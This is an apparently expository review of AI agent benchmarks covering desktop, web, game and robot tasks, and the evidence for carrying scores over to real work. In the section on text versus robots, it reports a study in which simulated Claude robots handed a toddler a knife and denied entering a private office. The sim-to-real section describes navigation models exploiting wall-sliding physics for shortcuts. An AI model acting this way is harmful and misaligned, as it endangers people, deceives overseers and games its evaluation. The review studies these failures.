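| Memory aid and guide | 25 | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

The checker marked between 9 and 14 completed tasks as failed in each set-up, often because of the format of the answer. These errors also distorted comparisons. By the checker's count, the agent with only the memory aid completed six fewer tasks when it was given ten more steps. After human review, the difference was one task.

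This audit can't show how often the checker gave credit for unfinished tasks, because nobody reviewed the runs that had passed. The corrections could only raise scores, so the corrected scores may still be too high.

### Memorised movements

A robot-arm test can check the goal accurately and still produce a misleading score. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. VLAs learn from human demonstrations of each task, and several score above 90%. But the test repeats the training tasks with the same objects, instructions and surroundings, and only small changes in the objects' positions, so a robot that has memorised the movement can meet the goal predicate without looking for the bottle. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of task validity.

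LIBERO-PRO tests for this by changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. In one demonstration, Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, and the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing altogether, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it made almost the same movement.

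Success reportedly "collapses" to 0.0%, but not for every model or every change. After the objects had moved, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks, while two other vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded. Most models coped well with reworded instructions and changes in the objects' appearance, but a robot repeating a memorised movement would also cope with these changes.

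*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven features of the tests, and the table shows success rates for five of those changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports the results for the newer model, ABot-M0, which had no extra training for the altered tests.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Robot's starting position | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60.8% |
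| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | 65.7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 83.9% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 94.9% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 94.1% |

The 2025 models did use their cameras, because their success rate fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every image. The models relied much less on language. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object.

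Fei and colleagues conclude that the models tend to ignore instructions, and the benchmark partly explains why. If a particular arrangement of objects always appears with the same task, a model can identify the task from the image, so training does little to make it use the instructions.

By late 2026, newer models handled many of these changes better, but some weaknesses remained. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success overall on LIBERO-Plus and 96.2% with altered starting positions, but 60.9% with altered camera views. On LIBERO-PRO, the policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) succeeded 93% of the time with reworded instructions but 18% when objects had moved. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds changes during the run. Among its static changes, the model X-VLA scored 100% under one and zero under several others.

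The best LIBERO-PRO result among these comes from a small company testing its own model. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) trained a robot policy on more than 130,000 simulated demonstrations with rearranged objects. It averaged 55% on changed positions and tasks, while the six earlier VLAs they compared it with reached at most 11%. To test whether the policy used the objects' locations, they shuffled the list of positions it received but left the camera images unchanged. Its success rate on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, which is good evidence that it wasn't just replaying movements.

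Singh and Kanjilal also show that an overall score can hide this problem. OpenVLA scores 52% overall on LIBERO-PRO even though it solves none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks. On the leaderboard, π0.5 averages 1% on changed tasks, but it averaged 26% in an independent rerun that took its instructions from the altered task files. Some of the apparent failure to follow new instructions may therefore have come from the instructions the harness supplied.

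## Tests that combine screens and 3D worlds

Researchers have tested whether screens and simulated rooms require quite different abilities by running the same models in both settings and by building tasks that need both a website and a kitchen. The results don't divide neatly between screens and 3D worlds. In the older tests, models' results on a web benchmark differed as much from their results on a phone benchmark as from those on a household one, and agents often failed in a simulated kitchen even when the harness described it in text.

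### The same models in five environments

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Agent Bench*, tested 17 models on 746 tasks in five environments:

| Environment | Tasks | What the agent sees | How it acts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, in OmniGibson | 181 | Camera image with labelled objects | Named skills such as "grasp" | 100 rounds |
| Minecraft | 116 | Image from the game | Scripts such as "craft", or a request to a separate controller | 100 rounds |
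| Android phone | 119 | Screenshot with set-of-marks | Taps and swipes | 25 rounds |
| Web, in WebArena-Lite | 165 | Screenshot with set-of-marks | Clicks and typing on numbered elements | 20 rounds |
| Web design | 165 | Screenshots of a faulty page and the intended one | Edits to the page's style rules | 10 rounds |

The household and web tests in *VisualAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) are similar in that the agent chooses numbered items, such as objects in a house or buttons on a web page. In a household example from the published version, the agent has to put some fruit in a compost bin. It tries `grasp(2.banana)`, learns that the banana is too far away, goes to the counter with `move(1.countertop)` and tries again. Liu and colleagues provided these skills because they wanted to test decisions rather than fine control.

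The models also did significantly worse at household tasks when the camera image had no labels, even though such models are good at naming objects in ordinary pictures. Liu and colleagues found something similar on screens when they trained one open model, CogVLM2, with and without set-of-marks. Without the marks, the model struggled to learn to give an element's position directly.

### Did the rankings agree?

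Nine of the models were commercial ones that worked from a prompt alone. These are their success rates:

| Model | Household | Minecraft | Phone | Web | Web design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 55.2% | 31.9% | 18.2% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4V | 36.5% | 47.4% | 26.9% | 18.8% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26.5% | 50.0% | 26.9% | 18.2% | 27.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.3% | 56.0% | 31.1% | 7.2% | 15.8% |
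| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.1% | 41.4% | 16.8% | 7.9% | 10.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.9% | 51.7% | 15.1% | 7.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.2% | 30.2% | 22.7% | 20.6% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 4.4% | 11.2% | 11.8% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.0% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 1.8% |

For these nine models, the rank correlation between the household and web rankings is 0.56, which looks like moderate agreement. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

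That number depends heavily on which models are included, though. Leaving out GPT-4o mini, which came first on the web and seventh in the household, raises it to 0.88. Keeping GPT-4o mini but leaving out the two weakest models, which were at or near the bottom everywhere, lowers it to about 0.05. So the household scores identified the weakest web models but barely predicted how the rest ranked.

The web ranking differs most from the other two, so the disagreement doesn't follow the line between screens and 3D worlds either. The household and phone rankings match closely, with a correlation of 0.90, or 0.77 without the two weakest models. The web ranking's correlation with each of them is 0.56, partly because the web test hardly separated the models. The top four completed between 30 and 34 of its 165 tasks, and GPT-4o mini came first by only three tasks.

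Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result is harder to attribute to chance. It came first in Minecraft and second on the phone tasks but completed only about 12 web tasks. All four OpenAI models did at least twice as well on the web as any other model. This may be due as much to how well the prompt suited them as to their ability to use websites.

GPT-4o also recovered from its mistakes less often on phone and web tasks than elsewhere. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because actions in these interfaces are often irreversible. The shorter round limits may also have contributed, since an agent with 20 rounds has less time to recover than one with 100. However, web design had the shortest limit, and GPT-4o apparently recovered well there.

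As of late 2026, the closest large comparison was between robot control and coding, rather than computer use. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares 21 language models' scores on 13 coding benchmarks with their ratings in the company's own index of robot-control benchmarks, and reports a rank correlation of 0.81. We would expect some correlation, because these models usually control a robot by writing code.

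The newest top models fit the pattern less well. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than expected from its coding scores, which on the index's scale multiplies its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Gemini 4 Carbon is much better than Gemini 4 Argon at coding but only slightly better at robot control. Playground, which sells evaluations to model developers, believes that some laboratories now train their models specifically for robots. If so, the two rankings could diverge further, because a laboratory can improve one skill without improving the other.

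### A recipe website and a kitchen

Running one model in two separate environments can't show whether it can use them together. Hong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Web Agents*, built about 1,500 tasks that need both a website and a simulated place:

- **Cooking (911 tasks).** The agent finds a recipe online and follows it in an AI2-THOR kitchen.
- **Shopping (216).** It compares prices and shop locations, orders an item and goes to the right shop to collect it.
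- **Navigation (144).** It gets directions from a map website and follows them through real street photographs of four American cities.
- **Geolocation (142).** It explores a street, looks things up on Wikipedia and works out where it is.
- **Travelling (110).** It visits landmarks and matches them to what Wikipedia has about them.

The formal structure is the same as for an ordinary benchmark, except that the observation has a web part and a physical part, and the action space covers both. On a website, the agent uses commands like those in WebArena, such as `click [id]`. In the kitchen, it uses named skills such as `SliceObject` and `CookObject`, and can teleport to an object. An extra command, `switch_environment`, moves it between the website and the kitchen.

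Many recipes come in pairs with the same name but different ingredients, equipment or difficulty, and the instruction adds a condition such as "use a tomato" to identify the right one. If the kitchen lacks an ingredient, the agent is supposed to buy it online. At the end, a program checks whether the food matches the target state, for example whether the apple is sliced. The websites and the kitchen are therefore both fairly tidy, and much of the difficulty comes from keeping track of progress.

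### Good on the web, poor in the kitchen

Hong and colleagues scored the web part and the physical part separately as well as together. The table gives the results of the best model in each type of task, which was GPT-4o for cooking and GPT-4o mini for the three outdoor types:

| Type of task | Web part | Physical part | Whole task | People, whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 69.4% | 48.6% | 34.7% | 90.3% |
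| Shopping | 39.4% | 34.3% | 25.5% | 92.6% |
| Travelling | 57.3% | 47.3% | 30.9% | 91.8% |
| Cooking, from images | 59.7% | 8.7% | 5.4% | 77.1% |
| Cooking, from text | 57.1% | 10.5% | 6.4% | 77.1% |

People found the kitchen harder too. They completed the web part of every cooking task, so all their failures were in the kitchen.

The two cooking rows are a rare test of structured observations for both the web and the 3D world. In the image version, GPT-4o saw web pages as screenshots with set-of-marks and the kitchen through a camera. In the text version, it got accessibility trees for the pages and, for the kitchen, a scene graph, which is a list of objects with their states and relationships taken directly from the simulator. Its overall score was only one percentage point higher with text, or about nine tasks if it attempted all 911, and it did slightly worse on the web part.

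Hong and colleagues interpret the higher text scores as a sign that models struggle to understand what they see while cooking. That may be right, but the low scores in both versions are more informative. In the text version, GPT-4o was given the objects' names and states, could teleport to any object, and could slice or cook with one command. It still got the kitchen part right only about a tenth of the time, even though it didn't have to interpret raw pixels or control an arm. Recipes are long, and the agent has to carry out every step on the right ingredient without losing its place. GPT-4o often managed part of this and met about 39% of the required conditions on average.

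Hong and colleagues compared an active agent with a passive one only on geolocation tasks. GPT-4o mini named the right city 73% of the time when it could only look at fixed images, and 85% of the time when it could walk around and search Wikipedia. The researchers added movement and web access together, so it's unclear how much each helped, though they noticed that even useless search results seemed to make the agents reason more confidently.

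### Is switching the problem?

To find out why agents failed at cooking, Hong and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's failures into types:

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the kitchen repeating irrelevant actions, without returning to the recipe | 23.6% |
| Switched back and forth without doing anything useful | 16.7% |
| Stayed on the website, clicking "next" through the recipe without cooking | 13.2% |
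| Did something other than what the recipe instructed | 11.8% |
| Made an error purely in the kitchen | 14.6% |
| Made an error purely on the web | 8.0% |

The paper counts the first four as "cross-domain" errors and gives their total as 66.6%, although they add up to 65.3%. It concludes that agents struggle mainly with combining the two worlds, rather than with either one alone.

The scores give this less support. If the two parts of a cooking task succeeded or failed independently, GPT-4o's text version would complete 0.571 × 0.105, or about 6.0%, of the whole tasks. It completed 6.4%, which shows no sign of an additional penalty for having to get both parts right. Switching could still lower the physical score, since an agent that never goes back for step four can't cook the dish. In that case, the claim depends on how the researchers sorted the failures.

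That sorting is open to question. In one of the paper's examples of a mismatch, an agent slices lettuce when the recipe calls for a sliced apple. The agent may have failed to connect the website to the kitchen, but it might make the same mistake with a written instruction and no website. In another example, the agent first takes a wrong action in the kitchen by trying to crack an egg that the recipe doesn't call for. It fails and then gets stuck, acting at random without going back to the website.

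Even when agents fail because of switching, the cause may not be the difference between the physical and digital worlds. Desktop agents also lose track of facts when they move between programs, as some did in OSWorld 2.0. A useful control would put the recipe on one website and a simple text-based kitchen on another. If agents got stuck just as often, the difficulty would be keeping track of a long task rather than combining two kinds of world. The study's models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may fail differently.

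### Playing 3D games with a keyboard and mouse

A first-person computer game is hard to classify as either a desktop benchmark or an embodied simulator, because the agent has the egocentric view of an embodied agent but acts with a keyboard and mouse, like a desktop agent.

The same mouse movement has different effects on a desktop and in a first-person game. In OSWorld, `moveTo(640, 410)` puts the pointer on a particular spot, which the agent can work out from the screenshot. In most first-person games, moving the mouse to the right turns the player's head, so the agent has to judge an angle instead of a position, and the angle depends on the game's sensitivity setting. Opening an inventory screen brings back the pointer and ordinary clicking, so a single run can require the agent to judge both angles and positions.

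SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, is an agent of this type. It is built on the company's Gemini model and acts through key presses and mouse movements. It sees only the screen, not the game's internal state. It performed much closer to the level of human players than its predecessor, SIMA, and could follow instructions in games it had not trained on. DeepMind said it still struggled with precise keyboard and mouse control and with reliably understanding complicated 3D scenes. Its memory was also short, because it had to respond quickly while the game kept running.

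Game-TARS, a 2025 model from ByteDance, uses keyboard and mouse input as a common action space for operating systems, websites and games. Its developers trained it on over 500 billion tokens, including recordings of people using all three. They report about twice the success rate of the previous best model on open-ended Minecraft tasks, and results close to those of human beginners in unfamiliar 3D browser games. In VisualAgentBench, the agent crafts a Minecraft tool by calling a script, so its Minecraft scores can't be compared with those of Game-TARS.

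*D2E* (2025) tested whether training on desktop data helps a robot. The data were recordings of people playing computer games rather than doing office work. They included 259 hours of human play, plus over 1,000 more hours in which a model labeled the key presses and mouse movements. After this training and further training on robot data, the *D2E* model succeeded in 96.6% of attempts on the LIBERO robot-arm tasks and 83.3% on the CANVAS navigation tests.

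These results show that a model first trained on game recordings can still become good at standard robot tests. They are weaker evidence that it learned something robots need from those recordings. OpenVLA-OFT, which wasn't trained on game recordings, scores 97.1% on LIBERO, where a robot can often succeed by repeating a memorised movement. The navigation result is perhaps a better place to look for transfer, since walking through a game has much in common with steering a robot through a building. A model trained on office work would not necessarily get the same benefit.

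### Claude Fable 5.2 on simulated robots

Developers of general-purpose models now report robotics results alongside coding and computer-use results. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it listed "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" among the model's pre-release achievements. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reports that the model scored more than twice as high as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on RoboDojo Sim, in tests that Anthropic ran.

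RoboDojo Sim is presumably the simulated half of *RoboDojo* (2026), which tests robot arms in simulation and in reality. The ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the scores and how the models gave their commands. GPT-6 Astra's RoboDojo scores have ranged from 9.7% to 81.9%, depending on the set-up. Anthropic must have used a set-up in which GPT-6 Astra did fairly badly, because a score can be more than doubled on a 100-point scale only if it is below 50. The lead might be smaller in a more helpful set-up.

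Fable 5.2 ranks ahead of GPT-6 Astra in independent results. In Playground's index, the leading models before Fable 5.2, including GPT-6 Astra, had odds of around 20 to 1 of outscoring an older robot model, π0. Fable 5.2 reached 50 to 1, and GPT-6.2 Astra overtook it about a week later with 104 to 1.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests Fable 5.2 on ten tasks in which it controls a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model runs in the kind of harness that programmers use for coding agents. It first gets five practice attempts at each task, in different scenes, and can keep only the files it writes during them, such as notes and code. It then has to do the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

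| Model | Score out of 100 | Attempts that fully succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 of 100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 of 100 |

The score includes partial credit, which accounts for 14.5 of Fable 5.2's points. Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Every model that Artificial Analysis tested walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package in every attempt. Most could usually play a melody on a toy piano. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

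The pattern seems to depend on how much of a task code can take over. Piano keys stay in place, so a model that has found them can write a program to press them in order. Folding laundry is harder to script because the pile starts in a different shape each time and changes shape as soon as the robot touches it. GPT-6.2 Astra also got perfect results on an abacus and on fitting a part to a cart, which suggests that precision alone doesn't make a task hard.

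The nearest published computer-use scores are for earlier versions of the model. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos Preview at 83.4% to 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified in June. Fable 5.1 scored 41.7% on OSWorld 2.0, and Fable 5.2 succeeded 43 times in 100 with the humanoid. The similarity is a coincidence, since OSWorld 2.0 has long office workflows and the humanoid test has short physical tasks that the model has practised.

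These Claude models have similar scores on OSWorld-Verified, all above 80%, so none of the scores could double. Scores on RoboDojo Sim are still low enough for one version to score twice as much as the last. The same general improvement can therefore produce a large jump on a robot benchmark and a small one on a desktop benchmark, so the difference doesn't show that the model has become better with robots than with computers.

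### The same situation in text and in a robot

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on the same six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and in simulations where the models controlled a robot. The models nearly always responded safely and honestly to the hypotheticals, but did much worse when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

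Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the results don't estimate how often a household robot would behave this way. They found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings. A model given a camera image has to notice a toddler and a knife itself, whereas a written scenario names these two key details for it, much as an accessibility tree lists the buttons on a page.

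That can explain the knife case better than the office case, where the model already had the relevant fact, or at least a suspicion of it, but denied it. Moving from text to a robot also changes more than the observation, because the model has to act over many steps instead of describing what it would do, while also attending to a control task. Giving the robot a written description of each scene while keeping its controls the same would show how much of the difference comes from what it sees.

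## From benchmark scores to performance outside the benchmark

A benchmark score shows how well one model in one harness did on one set of tasks. People usually want to use it to predict something else, such as whether an agent could do their computer work or run a robot in their kitchen. The evidence suggests that high scores predict performance fairly well on similar tasks and much less well on whole jobs. Low scores are harder to interpret, because the same model can fail in one harness and succeed in another.

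### From a desktop score to people's computer work

Suppose an agent scores 86% on OSWorld, and someone concludes that it is competent at ordinary computer work. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The agent really completed the tasks it got credit for.
2. It would do about as well on live websites and ordinary computers.
3. The benchmark's tasks resemble the ones people would give it.
4. An agent that can do such tasks can also do the larger jobs they belong to.

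The first premise is roughly right, although the checking scripts still make mistakes and an agent may have used code instead of the interface. The other three premises need separate evidence.

### Live websites

In 2022, Yao and colleagues took agents trained only in WebShop and ran them on amazon.com and ebay.com without further training. They used 100 of the shopping instructions and scored each purchase by hand. These are the shares of instructions that each agent, and a group of crowd workers, fully satisfied:

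| Shopper | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: search for the whole instruction, buy the first result | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Agent trained by imitation | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Agent trained by imitation, then reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| Ordinary crowd workers | 50% | 65% | 40% |

The trained agents did about as well on Amazon as in WebShop. They did somewhat worse on eBay, at 21%, but with 100 instructions that result is compatible with a true rate between 14% and 30%, so the drop may be due to chance.

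However, the imitation agent's lead over the simple rule shrank from about 20 points in WebShop to 8 on Amazon. Yao and colleagues think Amazon's better search engine helped the rule. If so, part of the agent's advantage in WebShop came from coping with a weak search engine, a skill that is less useful on a site with a good one. The experiment also kept the task the same and translated every page into WebShop's simple format, so it provides little evidence about how agents would perform other tasks on other websites.

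Online-Mind2Web is a broader test, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran agents on these tasks and had people judge the results. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks, but several other agents, including Browser Use, completed only about 30%. Browser Use's developers had reported 89% on WebVoyager, an older test that also uses live websites.

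Both tests use live websites, so that alone can't explain the difference between 30% and 89%. WebVoyager covers only 15 sites, and its tasks are easier. Running a test on live websites therefore doesn't make its scores realistic if its tasks are unrepresentative.

### Tasks that people choose

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) lets users decide what the agents should do. A user picks Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop and types an instruction, such as uploading a CV to a Slack channel. Two anonymous agents attempt the task in identical virtual machines. The user then watches recordings of both, says which did better, and judges whether each one succeeded.

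After filtering, the researchers had 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents. They converted the votes to Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds that users prefer the higher-rated agent. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rating, 1167.

CoAct-1, a system that coordinates several models and can run code, had the most notable drop. It led XLANG Lab's first OSWorld-Verified results with 60.76%, well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 43.9%. But it came fifth on users' tasks, where users judged it correct 41.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. CoAct-1 received only 110 votes, so its true rate could be from about 33% to 51%. Even the top of that range is well below its OSWorld-Verified score.

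Claude Sonnet 4 did better on users' tasks than on OSWorld, so the users' tasks weren't simply harder. Wang and colleagues found that agents with extra tools often chose the wrong tool or used tools badly on these tasks. That would explain how a system could lead on a fixed set of tasks but lose that lead on unfamiliar ones.

They describe the overall result as "striking ranking reversals", which is too strong for the other agents. They compare five directly with OSWorld: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, UI-TARS-1.5, Operator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the published ratings, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5 swap places.

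Wang and colleagues also divided 1,000 of the users' tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't. UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the similar tasks than on the others, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first on both. Some agents therefore seem better suited to tasks like OSWorld's than to computer work in general.

Users cared most about correctness, but they also preferred agents that corrected their own mistakes or asked a sensible question when the instruction was unclear. The original OSWorld gives no credit for either behavior.

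Even these tasks only approximate real demand. Of the 1,058 users, 821 were paid crowd workers who had to think of something to ask for. Someone delegating part of their own job might ask for longer tasks, involving files and accounts that no test machine contains. The agents are also from 2025, and the best current ones would probably do much better.

### From short tasks to paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests more directly whether agents can move from tasks to jobs. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid a professional to do, and evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard in 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, met it in 41.3%.

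Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists results on the index beside partial scores on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1, an updated version of the long-workflow test:

| Model | OSWorld 2.1, partial score | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 20.8% |

The difference between 89% and 41% exaggerates the gap because only the first column includes partial credit. Comparing finished work is fairer. Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the workflows in Anthropic's modified version of OSWorld 2.0, but matched the professional in only 17.9% of the freelance projects.

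Gaps between models' desktop scores also poorly predict the gaps between them on the index. Fable 5.2 is 2 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on OSWorld 2.1 but 20 points ahead on the index. GPT-6 Astra is 4 points behind Fable 5.1 on the desktop test but 3 points ahead on the index. When all the leading models pass most checkpoints, their desktop scores are too close together to show clearly which of them can finish a project.

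The freelance projects differ from desktop tasks in more than length. Many are in fields such as design and video, where the result has to look or sound right, so an agent might operate every program correctly and still produce an ugly logo. An agent could also write a good data analysis without clicking on anything. The index is therefore better evidence about freelance work than about using a computer, and even a perfect OSWorld score wouldn't imply a high score on it.

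### From a simulator score to a real robot

Predicting a real robot's performance from a simulator score requires a different set of premises:

1. The robot succeeded in simulation through a skill, and not by repeating a memorised movement.
2. The simulator's images and physics are close enough to reality for the result to carry over.
3. The real tasks resemble the simulated ones and allow the robot as much time.

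Tests with altered scenes have shown that the first premise is often false for LIBERO's standard tasks. The second premise can mean either that the policy that does better in simulation also does better in reality, or that a policy's success rate is about the same in both. A simulator can rank policies correctly even if they all do worse in a real room.

In a 2019 study, Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested whether model rankings in the Habitat simulator carry over to real robots. They scanned a laboratory to make a simulated copy, then ran nine navigation models in the copy and on a wheeled robot in the laboratory. With the settings from that year's Habitat competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, so a team that won in simulation had little reason to expect its model to outperform the others on a robot.

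The main cause was how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall would slide along it, and the models had learned to use this to take shortcuts. A real robot stops when it hits a wall. Kadian and colleagues changed the simulator's settings and raised the correlation to 0.844. They chose the settings because these gave a good match, so the figure may be somewhat inflated, but the study shows that one unrealistic detail can matter a lot.

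### Robot arms in simulation and in reality

Researchers can now compare simulators with a larger set of results from real robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of seven universities that use the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chooses any scene and task, runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which, and says which did better. The initial study ranked seven policies from 612 comparisons.

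Three papers report how well their simulators' results match RoboArena's. *RoboLab* (2026) and *MolmoSpaces* (2026) use conventional simulation, while *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a neural network that generates what the robot's cameras would show. The table gives the rank correlation and the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the results lie exactly on a rising straight line.

| Simulator | Comparison with RoboArena | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation |
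|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboLab* | Overall results of four policies | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Picking up objects, against 752 real tasks | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies, starting from RoboArena's own scenes | 0.970 | 0.989 |

These numbers look much better than Habitat's 0.18, but the first row is weak evidence. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a simulator with no predictive value would match the real ranking by chance about once in 24 tries. The *MolmoSpaces* results are also less certain for opening and closing things, because there were fewer real attempts.

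Matching rankings can also hide a serious failure. The ranking in *MESA* (2026), another simulated benchmark, broadly agrees with RoboArena's, but the policies in the two rankings share only their design. RoboArena's were trained on real data, while MESA's received extra training on simulated data. Without that extra training, the policies trained on real data succeeded too rarely in the simulator to be ranked. The benchmark may therefore help someone choose a training method, but it can't yet predict how a particular trained robot will perform.

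*Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) compares the size of simulated and real scores for 22 combinations of robot and task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated score was never more than 0.11 below the real one or 0.08 above it. This close match required careful work to make the simulated robots move like the real ones. *RoboColiseum* (2026), which also compares 22 combinations, acknowledges that such evidence covers only a limited set of robots and tasks.

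Simulated and real scores agree less closely when the real tasks differ from the simulated ones. *RoboDojo* has separate leaderboards for 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, and ten policies appear on both. The rank correlation between these policies' simulated and real success rates is 0.63. Much of the disagreement comes from InternVLA-A1, which came eighth in simulation and second on the real tasks. Without it, the correlation is 0.85.

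InternVLA-A1 ranked high in the real-world tests with only 13 successes in 180 attempts, 11 of them at stacking bowls or standing bottles upright. A different selection of real tasks could easily have put it near the bottom again. Real-world tests can be noisy too, so a weak correlation between benchmark scores and real-world results can come from noise in either.

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems both in RoboLab's simulator and on a real arm. AMP1 is a harness in which a general-purpose model, here Claude Opus 5.5, directs the arm by writing code and checking the results. The other two, FLUX 3 Action and π0.5, are trained specifically to control robots.

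| System | RoboLab simulation | Real robot, 108 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AMP1 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.8% | 96.3% |
| FLUX 3 Action | 42.9% | 45.4% |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 27.8% |

The three success rates fall in the same order in simulation and on the real tasks, and two of them hardly change. Some of this agreement must be coincidence, because the real tasks weren't copies of the simulated ones. π0.5 always succeeded at putting a cube and a banana in a bowl but never at putting lemons and an orange on a plate, so its average depends on how many tasks of each kind the researchers included.

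The comparison also favoured AMP1 because it could recover when a collision stopped the arm, whereas the same kind of error ended the other systems' attempts. Without this advantage, AMP1 still succeeded in 87.0% of attempts, far ahead of the other systems.

AMP1 also took much longer than FLUX. Its successful attempts averaged 280 seconds, including 211 seconds when the arm waited while the model reasoned. FLUX's successful attempts averaged 44 seconds. Bagherieh and colleagues acknowledge that AMP1 can't reconsider a movement while the arm is carrying it out. Their result therefore supports predictions about tidying a table of stationary objects, but not about catching an object as it falls off.

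### From a low score to a missing ability

It is tempting to conclude from a low score that a model can't do something. That follows only if nothing else could have caused the failures, and several parts of a test can make a capable model fail:

- **The step limit** can stop an agent too soon. If a task takes at least 20 actions, every agent scores zero with a limit of 15.
- **Low image resolution** can remove what the model needs to see, as when a harness shrinks a screenshot until small lettering is unreadable.
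- **The output format** can turn a correct decision into an invalid one. A model that writes "press the Add to Cart button" has chosen correctly, but a harness that accepts only `click [1582]` will reject the answer.
- **The rest of the harness** decides what the model remembers, which tools it has and how often it can check its work.

On the same 30 RoboLab tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 25.3% of the time in a harness called Astranomy and 84.7% of the time in one called AMP1. In Astranomy, Opus 5.5 can only move the robot's hand one small step at a time and can't run code. In AMP1, it can write code, plan a whole path, and use an editable 3D model of the scene. Someone who saw only the Astranomy result might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that Opus 5.5 couldn't control a robot arm.

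This comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most, since different teams built the harnesses and several things changed at once. Bagherieh and colleagues also changed features of AMP1 one at a time. When they replaced the camera images with written descriptions, Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 75.8% to 36.8%, probably because the descriptions left out details such as whether the gripper was lined up with an object. Ready-made routines for grasping and placing raised the weakest model's score by 17.6 points but lowered the scores of the four strongest models, so no single harness is fair to every model.

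A model may also fail because it lacks information. In a RoboDojo task based on Mahjong, the robot has to stand a tile at the end of a row. The scoring also requires the tile to be the right way up, but the instruction doesn't say so. Opus 5.5 succeeded 10% of the time until it was allowed to practise and keep notes. It worked out the missing rule by comparing a failed attempt with a successful one, and then succeeded every time.

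Across all 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks, practice raised the model's success rate from 26.4% to 84.1% without changing the model. The 84.1% figure is somewhat generous because the researchers repeated the practice five times for each task and used the most successful set of notes. Anthropic reports a different result, 39.4%, for Opus 5.5 on RoboDojo's simulated tasks.

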